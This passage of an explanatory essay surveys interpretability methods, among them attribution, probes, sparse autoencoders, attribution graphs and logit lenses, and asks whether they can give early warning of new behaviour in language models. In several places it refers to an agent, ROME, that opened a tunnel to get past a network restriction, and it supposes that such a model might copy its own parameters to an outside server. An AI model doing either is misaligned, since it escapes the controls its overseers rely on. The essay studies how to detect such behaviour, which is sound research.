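Explanations would be unnecessary if the model were simple enough to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using such models in medicine, criminal justice and similar fields. She reasons that a separate explanation cannot match a complicated model exactly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanations are right 90% of the time, users do not know which 10% are wrong. She also shows that saliency maps of one photograph look essentially the same for two possible labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the image matters but not what the network does with it.

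Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

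Rudin makes this case mainly for structured data, in which each column already means something. The usual reply is that large language models have no interpretable substitute of equal ability, and a recent survey by Barez and colleagues supports it. Concept bottleneck models, which route each decision through a list of concepts chosen by people, lose accuracy when the list omits something relevant. Models with sparse or modular structure also lose accuracy, although the survey describes this loss as recoverable with greater scale. If so, the reply may eventually stop being true. For now, a court can replace COMPAS with three rules, but the developer of a general language model has no comparable alternative. A concept bottleneck would also be a poor way to catch emergent behaviour, since it cannot discover concepts beyond its list.

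### Cost on language models

Attribution methods can run on language models, but the amount of computation depends on how finely they divide the input. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million, and for a 2,048-token prompt with each token as a part, the number of combinations has 617 digits. *llmSHAP* (2025) measured this exponential growth on inputs with four to ten parts and found that the running time of two approximations grew roughly in proportion to the number of parts. Another approximation adds the parts in a random sample of the possible orders. *TracLLM* (2025) explains that too few samples give poor estimates, while taking enough samples requires a great deal of computation for long inputs.

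Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation these methods need. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) scores larger, meaningful chunks of a prompt instead of individual tokens. In one code-generation example, two chunks received about 78% of the total score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that a method that scores individual tokens took 1,230 seconds to process 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens, or slightly over a second each. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds with a modest loss of quality. At that speed, it is practical to check a few thousand suspicious cases, but checking every conversation a company handles would take considerable computing time.

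A simpler approach is to remove one passage at a time and see how the response changes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs are needed to estimate the effect of removing each passage. Removal scores do distinguish *f* from *g*, since removing one input lowers the output by 1 in *f* and by 0.5 in *g*. But if either of two passages is enough to trigger a response, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

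Barez and colleagues consider attribution useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

### What people gain from explanations

The early user studies were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues had two versions of their discussion-group classifier. The first scored 94.0% on the original test but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere, while the second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The first had learned to rely on coincidences in the training data. For example, 99% of the training messages with the word "Posting" in their headers were in the atheism category. People recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, usually picked the better classifier after seeing explanations from both, whereas they would have picked the worse one if they had gone by the original test scores.

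In another experiment, the same researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the improvement.

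Later results are mixed. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes work in which people assisted by an AI outperformed the AI alone, but explanations of individual predictions brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence. It also cites a survey that found that user studies often had inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two controlled studies and offers a reason for the inconsistency. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive text, but they did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that people could not already see. If this is right, explanations are most useful when the model relies on something people would otherwise overlook.

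### Use in detecting new behaviour

The discussion-group experiment is the closest these methods come to early warning. People who saw the explanations anticipated a failure on new data that was not apparent from ordinary test scores. The case was favourable because the flaw already affected routine outputs and was visible in single words. When a behaviour has not yet appeared, investigators have no output to explain. They can use software to score an output that the model is unlikely to produce, such as a command that opens a tunnel, but they have to think of that output first.

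Attribution is more useful once a monitor or a user has reported something odd. Investigators can use the scores to guess which part of a prompt triggered the behaviour, then remove that part and rerun the model to check. This works less well when the cause lies in training. Ranking the words in ROME's task prompts might have explained very little, and ranking the words in a user's question would not have led OpenAI to the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins.

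## Methods that read concepts and computations inside a network

Researchers study a model's activations to read the computation between a prompt and an output, which input attribution skips. Activations are numbers, and a large language model produces thousands of them at every layer for every token, too many for people to interpret directly. The available tools convert them into a readable form, such as a score for one concept, a diagram of steps or a sentence, but each conversion loses some information.

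Most of these tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 axes, and the further the point lies in the direction for "French text", the more strongly the model represents its input as French. Barez and colleagues find that the assumption holds in some settings but not others. Goodfire, an American interpretability company, collects cases where the assumption is too simple in *The world inside neural networks*. For example, days of the week and months of the year lie around closed loops, and years in history lie along smooth curves. A tool designed to find one direction per concept may break such a loop into fragments without showing that they belong together.

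### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to tell whether a given concept is present. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model like ROME represents the idea of getting past a network restriction. The investigator collects some texts that involve the idea and some that do not, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one layer. The simplest probe then subtracts one average from the other:

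*w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

Here *μ*₁ is the average activation on texts with the concept, *μ*₀ is the average on texts without it, and *w* is the difference-of-means direction. To score a new activation *h*, the probe projects it onto this direction by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

score = *w* · *h*

If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, *w* would be (2, 0). The averages would score 6 and 2, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 4. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, so the probe classifies the concept as present. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

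A probe takes so little computation that a developer can run it on every token a model processes. Most attribution methods would take far too much computation to use this way. Probes can also show how many neurons a network uses to represent a concept, where a neuron is a single unit that contributes one number to an activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limited its probes to *k* neurons and varied *k*. In early layers, many concepts required a combination of neurons, while some concepts in the middle layers seemed to have a dedicated neuron.

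A probe finds only the concept it was trained on, so somebody has to name the concept and gather examples beforehand. The probe can also learn the wrong thing from those examples. If every text about getting past a restriction also mentions a firewall, it may learn to detect firewalls, as the husky classifier learned to detect snow. Researchers can check for one version of this problem by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it does equally well on those, its success reflects what the probe can memorise and is little evidence about the model.

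Even a probe that detects the right concept with high accuracy does not show that the model uses that concept. For example, a model that reads a firewall manual will represent network restrictions without acting on them. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers remove the direction *w* from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This test takes more work than training the probe.

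### Why single neurons mix concepts

Neurons are the most obvious place to look for unnamed concepts, because they already exist in the network and finding them requires no labelled examples. But many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *DUNE* (2026) describes one neuron in a small Gemma model from Google that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

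The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts stored in two neurons. The concepts are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart", so each neuron is involved in nearly all five. If "dog" and "heart" occur together, their directions add up to "apple" at about 62% of its normal strength, and the network can't distinguish the pair from a weak "apple". Such mistakes matter little as long as concepts rarely occur together. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a tiny network with 30 neurons had to represent 400 features. When features were common, it represented only 30 of them, each with its own neuron.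 It represented more when features were rare.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. A neuron may instead seem to mix concepts because it represents a concept that people do not recognise. The mixing also follows patterns. *Signal in the Noise* found combinations of seemingly unrelated concepts that interfered with one another in two small models, and used them to shift the outputs of larger models predictably without access to their internals.

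### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts overlap in the neurons, a second network might separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *h*, rewrites it as a long list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. The encoder and decoder are

*z* = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, the *W*s and *b*s are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and σ is a function that removes negative values. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

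Loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a constant that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use any combination of features that reproduced the activation. The researcher also fixes the length of each feature direction at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the directions to match. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features for each activation.

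The penalty can also produce a wrong answer. In the five-concept example, the activation for "dog" and "heart" together equals "apple" at strength 0.62. The penalty is 2λ for the correct description, since both features have strength 1, and 0.62λ for the incorrect one, so the autoencoder will output "apple". Overlaps are much smaller in a space with thousands of axes, but the method assumes that only a few features are active at a time and is least reliable when more are active.

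*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) recounts that Anthropic researchers first built a dictionary of more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons, then extracted about 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The autoencoder learns these features without labels, so researchers or language models read the texts on which a feature is strongest and propose a label. Researchers can then test the label by changing the feature's strength. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* describes a feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe code". Strengthening it made Claude write code with an exploitable bug, and suppressing it made the code harmless.

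### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation never quite matches the original. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features in 2024, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. An ability that separates GPT-4 from a much weaker model could therefore lie in what the autoencoder missed. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, suggesting that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

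Features that the autoencoder finds can be unreliable detectors. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction, which they call absorption. If the same happened to a feature for deception, it could activate on most lies but miss one particular kind. Larger dictionaries also split features. A small dictionary might have a single feature for "bank" that a larger one splits into several. This is helpful if the new features distinguish river banks from investment banks, but usually not if they only separate uses of the word by context. In poorly tuned autoencoders, between 10% and 50% of the dictionary may never activate.

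The dictionary also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if the pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 for a small Pythia model shared 42%. Across nine dictionaries trained for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

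Many of the unshared features have clear interpretations, which makes the lack of overlap matter more. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the second dictionary responded to fragments of words. An investigator who had trained only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the first feature existed. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, so making the dictionary bigger does not solve the problem. Longer training increased the overlap, and autoencoders with the penalty term agreed more often than TopK ones.

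*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. A feature from one run had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another, though their rule for a match is looser because it compares only the decoder directions. Most features came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group came back in almost none. These unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

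The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, but the autoencoders apparently divided that region up differently each time. This suggests that investigators should check that a single feature reappears in other runs before basing a claim on it. Gerasimov and colleagues show that pooling features from several runs gives a more stable dictionary with no apparent loss of accuracy.

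Their result is less reassuring for early warning than for general understanding. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and the researchers measured importance by the effect on ordinary text. A dangerous behaviour that has only begun to form would probably be rare and hardly affect average performance, so its features could easily be among those that appear in one run but not the next.

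### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders were worth using for practical tasks. AxBench, a benchmark built on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, compared ways of detecting a concept and of steering a model towards it. The difference of means was among the best detectors, prompting was the best way to steer, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly reported that an ordinary probe detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, including on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders.

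These tests all start with a named concept and labelled examples, so it is not very surprising that a tool trained on the examples does better than one that never saw them. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes and similar methods when the concept is known, and sparse autoencoders for finding out what a model contains. It is much harder to measure how well autoencoders do this, because nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts to compare with the ones they find.

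### Crosscoders

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two models produce two dictionaries, and the differences between them may come from the random seed. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several sets of activations at once. For two models, A and B, reading the same text, it computes

*z* = σ(*W*ₐ*h*ₐ + *W*ᵦ*h*ᵦ + *b*)

and then rebuilds the activations of A and of B from the same *z*, with a separate decoder for each. Every feature therefore has one direction in A and another in B. If its direction has a similar length in both, the models share the feature. If the length is close to zero in A and large in B, the feature probably belongs to B alone.

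Researchers first used crosscoders to follow features across the layers of a single model, but crosscoders can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning (model diffing) or two checkpoints from one training run. Investigators do not have to specify in advance what change they are looking for. However, the sparsity penalty can shrink a feature's direction to zero in a model that represents the concept only weakly, so a feature that looks new may already have been present.

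### Circuits and how researchers test them

Features and probes show which concepts are present in a network. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one computation. To find one, researchers work out how the model gets from one concept to the next. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used evidence from image models to argue that researchers can find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons.

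The basic test is ablation. Researchers switch off one part of the network, by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and see what changes. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compares this to how biologists study a mouse, and remarks that hardly anyone would analyse an ordinary computer program that way. Ablation, like removing passages from a prompt, can miss a part that matters if another part can do the same job.

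Activation patching is more specific. As *What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples* explains, it uses a "clean" input and a "corrupt" one. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on the prompt about Italy but replaces the activation of one part with its value from the prompt about France, then measures how far the answer moves towards "Paris":

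Recovery = (*p*(patched) − *p*(corrupt)) / (*p*(clean) − *p*(corrupt))

If the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 on the clean prompt, 0.1 on the corrupt one and 0.5 after patching one part of the network, that part recovers half of the difference. Repeating this for every part shows where the network carries the information about the country. It reveals only what differs between the two prompts, so it does not show the parts that recognise a question about capitals, which both prompts require.

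### Attribution graphs

Testing every part in this way is slow, and the parts are often neurons or groups of neurons with no clear meaning. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, instead trace the computation between features. They rely on a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. Language models alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks of neurons that process each token separately. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of these blocks using sparse features, each of which can affect the output of its own layer and every later one.

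Barez and colleagues describe how researchers then build a replacement model for a single prompt. They substitute the transcoder for the blocks of neurons, hold the attention patterns and certain scaling factors at the values the original model computed, and add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors. With those quantities fixed, the strength of each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, apart from the effect of its activation threshold. Software can draw each contribution as an arrow and discard the weak ones, leaving a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next word.

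In Anthropic's best-known example, from its 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had relied on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic also found cases of planning, and Ameisen says that a model often decides what it will say several tokens ahead and chooses its next word accordingly.

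The researchers reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On the others, a warning system would have had little information to use. Even the successful graphs do not explain why the model attended to one word and ignored another, because they take the attention patterns as given. The corrections make the replacement model match the original exactly, but they hide whatever computation the transcoder missed. Without these corrections, the replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of prompts.

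Another obstacle is the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders. The number of parameters in a set grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and training a set for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, took about 3,844 hours on Nvidia's H100 processor. This is reasonable if the set is used for many analyses. But each graph covers one prompt, so an investigator who wants to trace an unexpected behaviour must first have a prompt that produces it.

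### Readouts in words

Other tools use the model's own vocabulary. At the last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix that gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer's activation to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. Running it at every layer shows how the prediction develops. If a forbidden command ranked first at layer 20 and had disappeared by layer 30, an investigator would have evidence of something the output doesn't show. The logit lens needs no training and no list of concepts.

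The logit lens assumes that the earlier layer uses the same format as the last one, which is often untrue near the start of a network. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a small adjustment for each layer. The Jacobian lens, a more recent tool from 2026, uses a table of how fast each output of a computation changes with each of its inputs, called a Jacobian. This can link an activation in the middle of the network to the words that the activation makes more likely further on. Barez and colleagues associate the logit lens with the model's predictions and the Jacobian lens with its "computational dispositions". As with saliency maps, rates of change describe small changes best, so the Jacobian lens may miss a disposition that shows only when the situation changes a great deal. All these lenses also return single tokens, which can be hard to interpret. A list such as "around", "port"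 and "allow" might reflect a plan to bypass a firewall, or it might be unrelated to one.

The most readable tools describe activations in whole sentences. With Patchscopes, a researcher copies an activation into a separate prompt that asks the model to describe it. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations, so an investigator could ask it what the model being studied is trying to do. Its training data pairs activations with correct answers, which researchers know because they set up the situations that produced the activations. To give early warning, it would have to answer questions about situations nobody has set up, where researchers have no known answers to check its output against.

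A fluent description may also be a guess. Activations contain a good deal of information about a conversation's topic, so a language model that detects computer security in them could plausibly describe an attempted break-in even if none was under way. Labels for sparse autoencoder features have a related weakness. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders were trained on language models that had random parameters and had learned nothing, yet still produced features with plausible automatic labels.

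*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets out two ways to check a description of what a neuron represents. If the description is "the years from 2000 to 2003", the first check is to run the model on many texts and see whether the neuron is active on those years and inactive on others. The second is to give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2001 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. The researchers applied both checks to descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on the behaviour tested.

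### Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable after all

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread the evidence for superposition. According to the Hindustan Times, he used current AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them.

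Cammarata's leading example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* had presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also responds to foxes, pool tables and V-shaped flames, and round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

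Cammarata proposes that most apparent mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns. Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and more recent model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

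Zvi cautions that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a direct comparison. The two figures come from different models and use different standards. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers scored it by how well a model could predict the neuron's activity from the description alone. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. The new sample was judged on whether each neuron has one main meaning, which a neuron can have even if no short description predicts its activity well. With 500 neurons, the sampling error in the 70% figure is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from what counts as a single meaning.

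In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but says that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. He also doubts that readable neurons would be enough. According to the Hindustan Times, he thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one that represents socks.

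The objection is serious even though the example is deliberately absurd, because labels for individual neurons do not describe what combinations of neurons do, and even a thousand neurons have nearly half a million possible pairs. Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, because each neuron that researchers explain limits the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. He expects that mapping a whole network may be easier than looking for one fuzzy concept such as deception. However, he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper that should give the details had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on it.

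If he is right, the practical gain would be considerable, because neurons are part of the model itself. A catalogue of them would not depend on the random seed of a second network or leave a reconstruction error. The checks in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* would be a good way to test his claim, since they measure whether a label predicts when a neuron is active and what happens when someone changes that neuron.

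### Finding a concept that nobody named

Probes can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for, and activation patching needs a pair of prompts that differ in whatever the investigator already wants to study. Sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and catalogues of neurons can reveal something unexpected. The logit lens and attribution graphs can too, but only on prompts that somebody thought to run. A model that describes activations could in principle mention anything, but the investigator has to decide which activations to give it and whether to believe the answer.

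Some searches can start from a model's parameters and use very little text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used the parameters of GPT-2 Small and a single sample text to find neurons that respond to the general character of the surrounding passage. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, a distinction that researchers could easily leave out of even a long list of concepts to probe for.

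Outsiders can also try such searches, at least on models whose parameters are public. The online catalogue Neuronpedia hosts ready-made autoencoders for the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, among others. Reading the results is harder than producing them. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 65 years without breaks to look through the 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Investigators therefore depend on automatic labels, which have the errors described above, or on some way of narrowing the search. A crosscoder narrows it to features that differ between two models, so it is more practical than a full dictionary when investigators have an earlier version of the model to compare.

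## Why explaining a behaviour does not by itself predict new behaviour

Suppose investigators had fully explained how ROME came to open its tunnel, finding, for example, that a feature for blocked connections activated a feature for workarounds, and that suppressing either one stopped the command. They could still conclude very little about whether ROME would do something it had never done, such as copy its own parameters to an outside server. The explanation covers only what certain parts of the network did on certain inputs at one point in training. To predict the new behaviour, the investigators would also have to make several assumptions, any of which could be false: that those parts work the same way on other inputs, that no rival explanation fits the evidence equally well, that further training has not changed the mechanism, and that the mechanism will not combine unexpectedly with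 other parts of the network.

### Explanation and prediction in the philosophy of science

In their 1948 article "Studies in the Logic of Explanation", the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. In both, a person deduces an event from general laws and a description of the conditions beforehand. They differ only in whether the person already knows that the event happened. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer placed in hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, giving the mercury more room. Anyone who knew the laws and the conditions could have predicted the drop. On this view, an explanation that could not have served as a prediction is incomplete. Hempel and Oppenheim also held that a property is emergent only relative to a theory, and stops being emergent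 once a better theory allows people to deduce it.

Michael Scriven objected in 1959, in "Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory", that biologists can often explain what they could not have predicted. After a flood, for example, biologists can reasonably say that some animals survived because they could swim, but nobody could have predicted their survival without predicting the flood. Scriven also used the example of paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis seems to explain paresis, but most people with syphilis never develop it, so a doctor who predicted it for every such patient would usually be wrong. Hempel replied that, for this reason, syphilis alone is not an adequate explanation. Whoever is right about the word "explanation", the same problem could arise in interpretability, because a model may need some internal structure before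 it can do something dangerous, while most models with that structure may never do it.

Evolutionary biology has also produced a famous successful prediction, which *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends as a model for AI research. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that its pollinator must be a moth with a tongue of similar length, and biologists found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin could predict the moth without working out how it evolved, because he knew a condition that any pollinator would have to meet. Researchers rarely know a comparable condition for the behaviour of a language model.

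There may be no shortcut for predicting some outcomes. In "Weak Emergence" (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules that govern the parts, but people can derive it only by simulating the system step by step. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules are simple, but people learned by running them that one starting pattern of five live cells keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into a stable or repeating arrangement.

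A behaviour is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense if it can be derived only by simulating the system. Anyone with access to a finished language model can run it on a single prompt and see what it does, but there are far too many prompts to try, and developers cannot safely stage some of the situations that matter most. For a model that does not exist yet, the equivalent of a simulation is to train it. Not everything about a model is weakly emergent, however, because developers can forecast its final loss from smaller training runs. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a similar shortcut exists for a particular dangerous behaviour.

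### Explanations that fail on new inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examining a model's internals can predict how it will handle inputs unlike those it was trained on. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so either rule would label them all correctly. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 new strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as "))((", to see which rule it had learned.

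All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but they differed widely from one another on new ones. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 accepted the new strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. These models did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have produced many errors. The researchers suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a correct explanation of how these models handled familiar strings would have omitted the rule they followed on new ones.

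Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow by examining its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. They looked for heads whose attention on familiar strings distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. However, about a third of the models that followed this rule had no such head, so its absence did not reliably predict which rule a model would follow.

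The signal from attention heads also worked on models that the researchers had set aside, with an AUROC of 0.85, but a forecast from three training settings, including the number of layers, did better at 0.95. When they set aside every model trained with one combination of settings, the forecast from settings fell to 0.54, barely better than chance, while the forecast from attention heads scored 0.73. This second test is closer to the situation of a company with a new kind of model. It suggests that internal evidence may be most useful when there is little experience with similar models, although a signal with an AUROC of 0.73 would make a weak alarm.

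Ablation, the usual test of a mechanism, would have suggested that attention hardly mattered if the researchers had run it only on familiar strings. When they forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, accuracy on those strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on new strings changed substantially. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match). One type of head that predicted the nesting rule also worked against it, since models with these heads followed the rule more closely after the ablation.

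Li and colleagues found a similar signal in 79 larger models that turned English statements into questions. Of the models with a particular kind of attention head, 76% followed a rule based on sentence structure on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of the models that followed this rule had the head. In this case, ablating the heads made almost no difference to the outputs. This is good evidence that internal patterns can predict new behaviour even if they do not cause it. But the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance and could compare many models trained on the same task. A company checking whether its one large model will misbehave usually has neither advantage.

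Biderman and colleagues cite a related problem in BERT, an early language model from Google. Single neurons and directions in BERT appeared to represent simple concepts, partly because researchers had inspected them using narrow datasets. Biderman and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on inputs where the proposed mechanism would still work but the shortcuts that could imitate it would fail.

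### Several explanations of one network

Two functions can have identical Shapley values and still behave differently, and full mechanistic explanations have a similar weakness. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either. Their network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every circuit in it and test whether each one computed XOR on its own.

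They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Each circuit also had several consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, 535.8 on average, for more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then tried the opposite approach, proposing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other matched the activations perfectly, including matches for both. All of these explanations were correct by the standards that interpretability researchers normally use.

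The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one, and choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the ambiguity. More encouragingly, networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, though the decline stopped at about four operations. This may mean that a network with more to do has less room for alternatives. Nobody can check directly whether the problem shrinks in large language models, because enumerating their circuits is impossible. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who believes it disappears at scale should have to show why.

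Different explanations of a system can make the same predictions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, which leaves little room for rival explanations of the XOR network to predict different outputs. A language model receives far more varied inputs, so two explanations that match on every prompt an investigator tried could predict different outputs for the next one.

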